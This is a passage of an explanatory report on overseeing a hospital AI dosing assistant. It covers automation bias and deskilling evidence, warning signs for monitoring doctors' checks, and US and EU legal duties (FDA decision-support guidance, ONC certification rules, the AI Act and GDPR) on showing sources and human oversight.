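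The two studies are compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. Their study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

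Other colonoscopy research is somewhat reassuring. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) defends a long-term study in which doctors maintained their detection rates, though it urges caution. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in a retrospective study of six doctors, report that those who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. The evidence doesn't establish that AI causes lasting skill loss, and none of it concerns prescribing. But the Polish result is serious enough that the hospital should measure how well its doctors perform without AI.

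Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately auditing performance with and without AI, and scheduling periods of practice with the AI off. The hospital could give each doctor 20 test cases without the assistant every six months. It needs a first round before launch as a baseline, because if doctors working alone later become worse, the assistant will seem to help more than it does. Budzyń's team raised the same concern about trials of AI in colonoscopy. Doctors may not need much persuading to take part. Scientific American reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

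### Warning signs and responses

Most of the signs below could also have a harmless cause, so the first response is usually to check the cause. The hospital should decide in advance who can suspend the assistant and at what level. If its safety calculation assumed that doctors catch half of the errors, a catch rate clearly below half means the calculation no longer holds.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Response |
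|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve faster than they could read the claims | Approval has become routine | Run seeded errors, and reduce the number of approvals each doctor must give |
| Overrides fall close to zero | The assistant has improved, or doctors have stopped checking | Have a pharmacist review a random sample of accepted recommendations |
| Doctors rarely open the sources | The screen already shows enough, or nobody looks | Compare catch rates for errors visible on the screen and errors behind a link, then move decisive facts onto the screen |
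| Many overrides give the same reason | One fault affects many patients | Suspend the affected recommendations until someone repairs the fault |
| Doctors reject many right recommendations | Earlier errors or seeded errors have made them suspicious | Show the evidence more clearly, and seed fewer errors |
| Doctors dismiss nearly every alert of one kind | The alert is irrelevant, or doctors no longer read it | Review a sample of dismissals, then remove the alert or make it more specific |
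| The catch rate for seeded errors falls | Vigilance is declining | Lighten the workload and add a check that uses different evidence, or suspend the assistant if the rate is below the agreed level |
| Doctors do worse on cases without the assistant | They are losing skill or have changed their habits | Schedule regular work without the assistant, then test again |
| Pharmacists correct more doses after an update | The update introduced a fault | Return to the previous version and repeat the test |

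## Meeting legal duties on sources and human oversight

Some legal rules require a supplier to describe a decision-support system, such as how it works, which patients it suits and how accurate it was in tests. Others require someone to show the sources behind a specific recommendation, such as the date of the blood test that led to a recommendation to halve a dose. Most of the rules in the United States and the European Union require little more than a description of the system, which can't show a doctor that the blood test is out of date.

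### The FDA's four criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, the US Congress took some clinical software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
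3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but its supplier has to follow the rules for medical devices, which can include getting FDA clearance before selling it. The fourth criterion therefore gives suppliers a reason to show the basis of a recommendation, but it puts no duty on the hospital or the doctor. Because it depends on what the supplier intends the software to make possible, a supplier can meet it even if no doctor ever opens a source.

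The FDA issued its current interpretation on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. It isn't binding, and suppliers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its accompanying documents include the information in the left column below. The entries in the right column are invented.

| Recommended information | What the hospital's supplier could write |
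|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | "For doctors adjusting routine doses of this drug in adults" |
| Inputs the software needs, how to obtain them, and their required quality | "A kidney reading no more than two days old" |
| How the developers built and validated the system, with the data and clinical results | A plain summary of the search and the model, with the dosing errors found in testing |
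| Facts about this patient, and anything missing or unexpected | "Reading of 28 from 3 March. Ward system not searched." |

Only the last row concerns a single recommendation, but the FDA gives more detail on it elsewhere in the guidance. The software should identify a guideline by its date or version and show how the patient's details match the guideline's conditions. Software that gives drug information should display the source prominently and provide a way to reach an up-to-date version. The FDA also warns against overloading the reader and suggests putting the facts that matter most to the decision first.

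The FDA's examples show how much a program has to disclose to pass. One program, which lists treatments for kidney failure, can pass because it explains how the patient fits the guideline and reports any expected information missing from the record. Another, which ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, fails because the doctor can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match her patient. A bare citation to a trial may therefore not be enough.

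### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA argues that automation bias is stronger in urgent decisions, because people rely more on a system's suggestion when they have no time to consider other information. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore can't meet the fourth criterion, however well it displays its sources.

The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports this concern with a single paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. One paper is thin support, but the small effect of the countdown in the pathology experiment adds some newer evidence. This effect is a better reason for caution than for excluding a whole class of software.

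The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA also doesn't define "time-critical". Cooley's summary gives a response within 24 hours as an example of urgency, but in the FDA's own example, 24 hours is the period for which the software predicts a heart attack or similar event, not the doctor's deadline. The FDA's list of software that could escape device rules includes a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests fluids. So a same-day decision isn't necessarily too urgent for software to escape those rules, but a response to a sepsis alarm clearly is.

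In its examples of software that doesn't count as a device, the FDA assumes that the intended user will have enough time to understand the evidence. An overworked doctor may not have that time, but the hospital's schedule doesn't affect whether the supplier's product is a device.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options. It still does, but now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how a supplier should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

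The FDA also moved its treatment of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. The 6 January version still had some of the old wording under the third, as the National Law Review pointed out, but the 29 January correction removed it. The move makes little practical difference because software has to meet all four criteria.

The guidance now asks for less technical detail. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, the summary of the system's method only has to let the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. That is sensible for a doctor, who has little use for a description of a model's architecture. However, the guidance doesn't explain what counts as the basis when a language model wrote the recommendation. Covington calls the guidance silent on AI, which is nearly right, since it mentions AI techniques only once, in a list of methods that a supplier might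 describe.

### The hospital's assistant as a possible device

The hospital's assistant should meet the first two criteria, because a laboratory result already in the patient's record counts as medical information. The third is harder to meet because "Halve the dose" is a specific treatment instruction, so the supplier would have to argue that no other option is clinically appropriate. But the reading is nine days old, and repeating the blood test first is an obvious alternative. A safer screen would offer the half dose, the full dose and a new test as options, with the reasons for each.

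The screen that shows evidence beside each claim comes much closer to meeting the fourth criterion than the one with numbered links, partly because it shows the date of the reading. In the FDA's example of a program that uses a lung patient's step counts, the doctor must be able to see the inputs, including the date of the measurement. The supplier would still have to add the system's purpose, data requirements and test results.

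The case of the missing kidney reading of 41 is less clear. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and a newer reading is plainly material. But the software found an older reading in the expected place, so it would report nothing missing. The guidance doesn't call for suppliers to list the systems they failed to search, or for anyone to check that a cited passage supports its claim. A genuine trial report could therefore be cited for the false sentence about bleeding.

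Suppliers generally make the initial decision about whether their products meet the four criteria. If a supplier wrongly decides that its product isn't a device, hospitals may use the product before the FDA looks at it. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals doesn't qualify for this exemption.

### Source attributes in American health records

A separate set of rules covers electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

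ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, gave developers of certified software until the end of that year to make "source attributes" available for the software's decision-support tools. These are facts about a tool's origin, purpose and quality. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 attributes for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. The table draws on that article and on the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association.

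| Subject | Main source attributes |
|---|---|
| Origin | Bibliographic citation, developer, source of funding, dates of release and revision |
| Patient data used | Demographic details, social circumstances, health assessments |
| Purpose | Type of output, intended use and patients, uses outside its scope |
| Development | Training and test data, method of validation |
| Quality | Performance, known risks and limits, maintenance and monitoring |

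Developers had to give users these facts in plain language, but could put them behind a click or a link instead of on the main screen. For predictive tools, developers also had to identify and manage risks.

The attributes would have shown the hospital's doctor who built the assistant, who paid for it and which patients its developers tested it on. The bibliographic citation might have led her to the dosing guideline. None of the attributes would have included the date of this patient's blood test. The duty also covered only tools that came as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. An assistant bought separately could therefore fall outside it.

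### Why ONC removed them

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes and the risk-management duty, effective 28 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the removal covers both predictive tools and tools that follow fixed, evidence-based rules.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, describes the cuts as removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements". ONC argues that developers will have more time for what their customers need, and that cheaper certification will attract competitors and give hospitals more choice. It also wants to focus certification on modern interfaces for exchanging health data. ONC makes these arguments for the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven.

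For several of the removed criteria, ONC also argues that the market will keep supplying features that are already widespread. It cites 2024 survey data showing that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had certified records. This argument is reasonable for an established feature such as recording a family's medical history, but it would be weak for the source attributes of predictive tools, which developers did not have to supply until the end of 2024.

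The survey also doesn't show whether clinicians read the attributes. Many probably didn't, since a link was enough to comply and people seldom opened sources in the experiments described earlier. But the attributes can also be useful away from the bedside, when a hospital is choosing a product. A pharmacist comparing two products needs this information only once, and her choice then affects every patient.

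ONC received more than 6,400 comments on its proposal. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500 reports that other commenters warned deregulation would shift work from developers to hospitals, which would have to check products themselves and negotiate for information they used to get automatically. Developers might also sell the removed features back to hospitals as extras.

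ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these features, and that separate prices would at least be visible. Its economic analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than pass them on. The commenters seem to have the stronger argument, at least for small hospitals. A large hospital group can refuse to buy a product without a description of its training data, but a rural hospital with one practical supplier has little bargaining power. ONC did give way on the privacy and security criteria, which it had proposed to remove but kept.

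Other duties may still require some of the same information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* mentions customer contracts, FDA requirements and laws against discrimination. Of these, the hospital can write only the contract.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness.

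The hospital's assistant would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect excessive doses and drug interactions. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the duties below would not apply to them directly, so a supplier should check the current text.

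Under Article 13, the supplier must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, any ability the system has to explain its output. Even excellent instructions may contain no information about the individual patient whose dose a doctor is setting.

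Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when it gives recommendations for people to decide on.

Awareness is a weak standard because the Act doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A supplier might try to comply with just a paragraph of training material or an on-screen warning, although warnings have had mixed results in experiments. Technical standards could make the duty more precise, but they were late, which was one reason the duty was postponed.

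Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't mention time, though support might include it. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. More usefully for the patient, it must ensure that the input data it controls is "relevant" to the system's purpose. A nine-day-old reading is arguably not relevant when a newer one exists, though the Act doesn't mention the age of data here.

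If an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a rejected job applicant could use it, but a patient whose doctor used a medical device and halved their dose could not.

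The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably start to matter in practice when those duties do. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

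Suppliers and users who breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't apply these fines to breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends largely on national law.

### Data protection and two judgments on credit scores

European hospitals have had to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example when the person gives explicit consent, but the organisation must then usually offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The conditions for these exceptions are tighter when the decision is based on health data.

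The Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (2023) made it less safe for a hospital to assume that a doctor's signature takes it outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold these scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

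The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank made the decision but didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

That concern is weaker in a hospital, because the hospital can demand information from its supplier and its doctors see the patient. But a doctor who approves every dose without checking it is in much the same position as the bank. The Court didn't define how much reliance is "strong", and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove strong reliance, since the system may be accurate. Records of the doses doctors chose before seeing the advice would be better evidence that they exercise their own judgement.

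Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If the organisation didn't collect the data from the person, it must also give any available information about where the data came from. If it makes an automated decision under Article 22, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information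 is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The hospital could give such an explanation in one sentence: "The assistant would not have recommended the half dose if your kidney reading had been 30 or above." A patient who remembers being told about a reading of 41 could object at once. A request for her data should also return both readings, because the right covers data in all the hospital's systems. However, the hospital normally has a month to reply, and by then she may have taken the wrong dose for weeks.

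Article 5 is the provision closest to the hospital's fault, though it is less well known in discussions of AI. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, whether or not a decision is automated. It doesn't require the screen to show the date, but a hospital that knows its main database misses newer results would struggle to defend using it for dosing.

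### Which duties reach a single recommendation

| Duty | Who must comply | From when | Describes the system | Shows sources of one recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act, fourth criterion | Suppliers that want to avoid device rules | December 2016, with current guidance from 29 January 2026 | Yes | Partly, under non-binding guidance |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Developers of certified records | End of 2024 until 28 December 2026 | Yes | No, though a citation could lead to a guideline |
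| AI Act, Article 13 | Suppliers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers | Same dates | Yes, its limits | Only if users need them to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using the system | Same dates | No | No, but input data must be relevant |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using Annex III systems | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice | Its role in the decision | Main elements of the decision, on request |
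| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisations that control the data | May 2018 | Logic of automated decisions | The person's data and its available source, on request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that control the data | May 2018 | No | No |

The FDA's guidance comes closest to requiring that doctors see sources on screen before they decide, but a supplier can avoid following it by having its product regulated as a medical device. In Europe, patients and applicants hold the rights to individual information, and these rights usually help only after the decision.

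A hospital that wants dated sources beside each claim should require them in its purchase contract. The contract can also oblige the supplier to show the date and origin of every patient value, identify the version of each guideline, name any system the search left out, and let the hospital plant errors during testing. It can ask for the source attributes that American developers no longer have to provide. It should also make the supplier give notice before changing the model, so that the hospital can repeat its tests before doctors use the new version.
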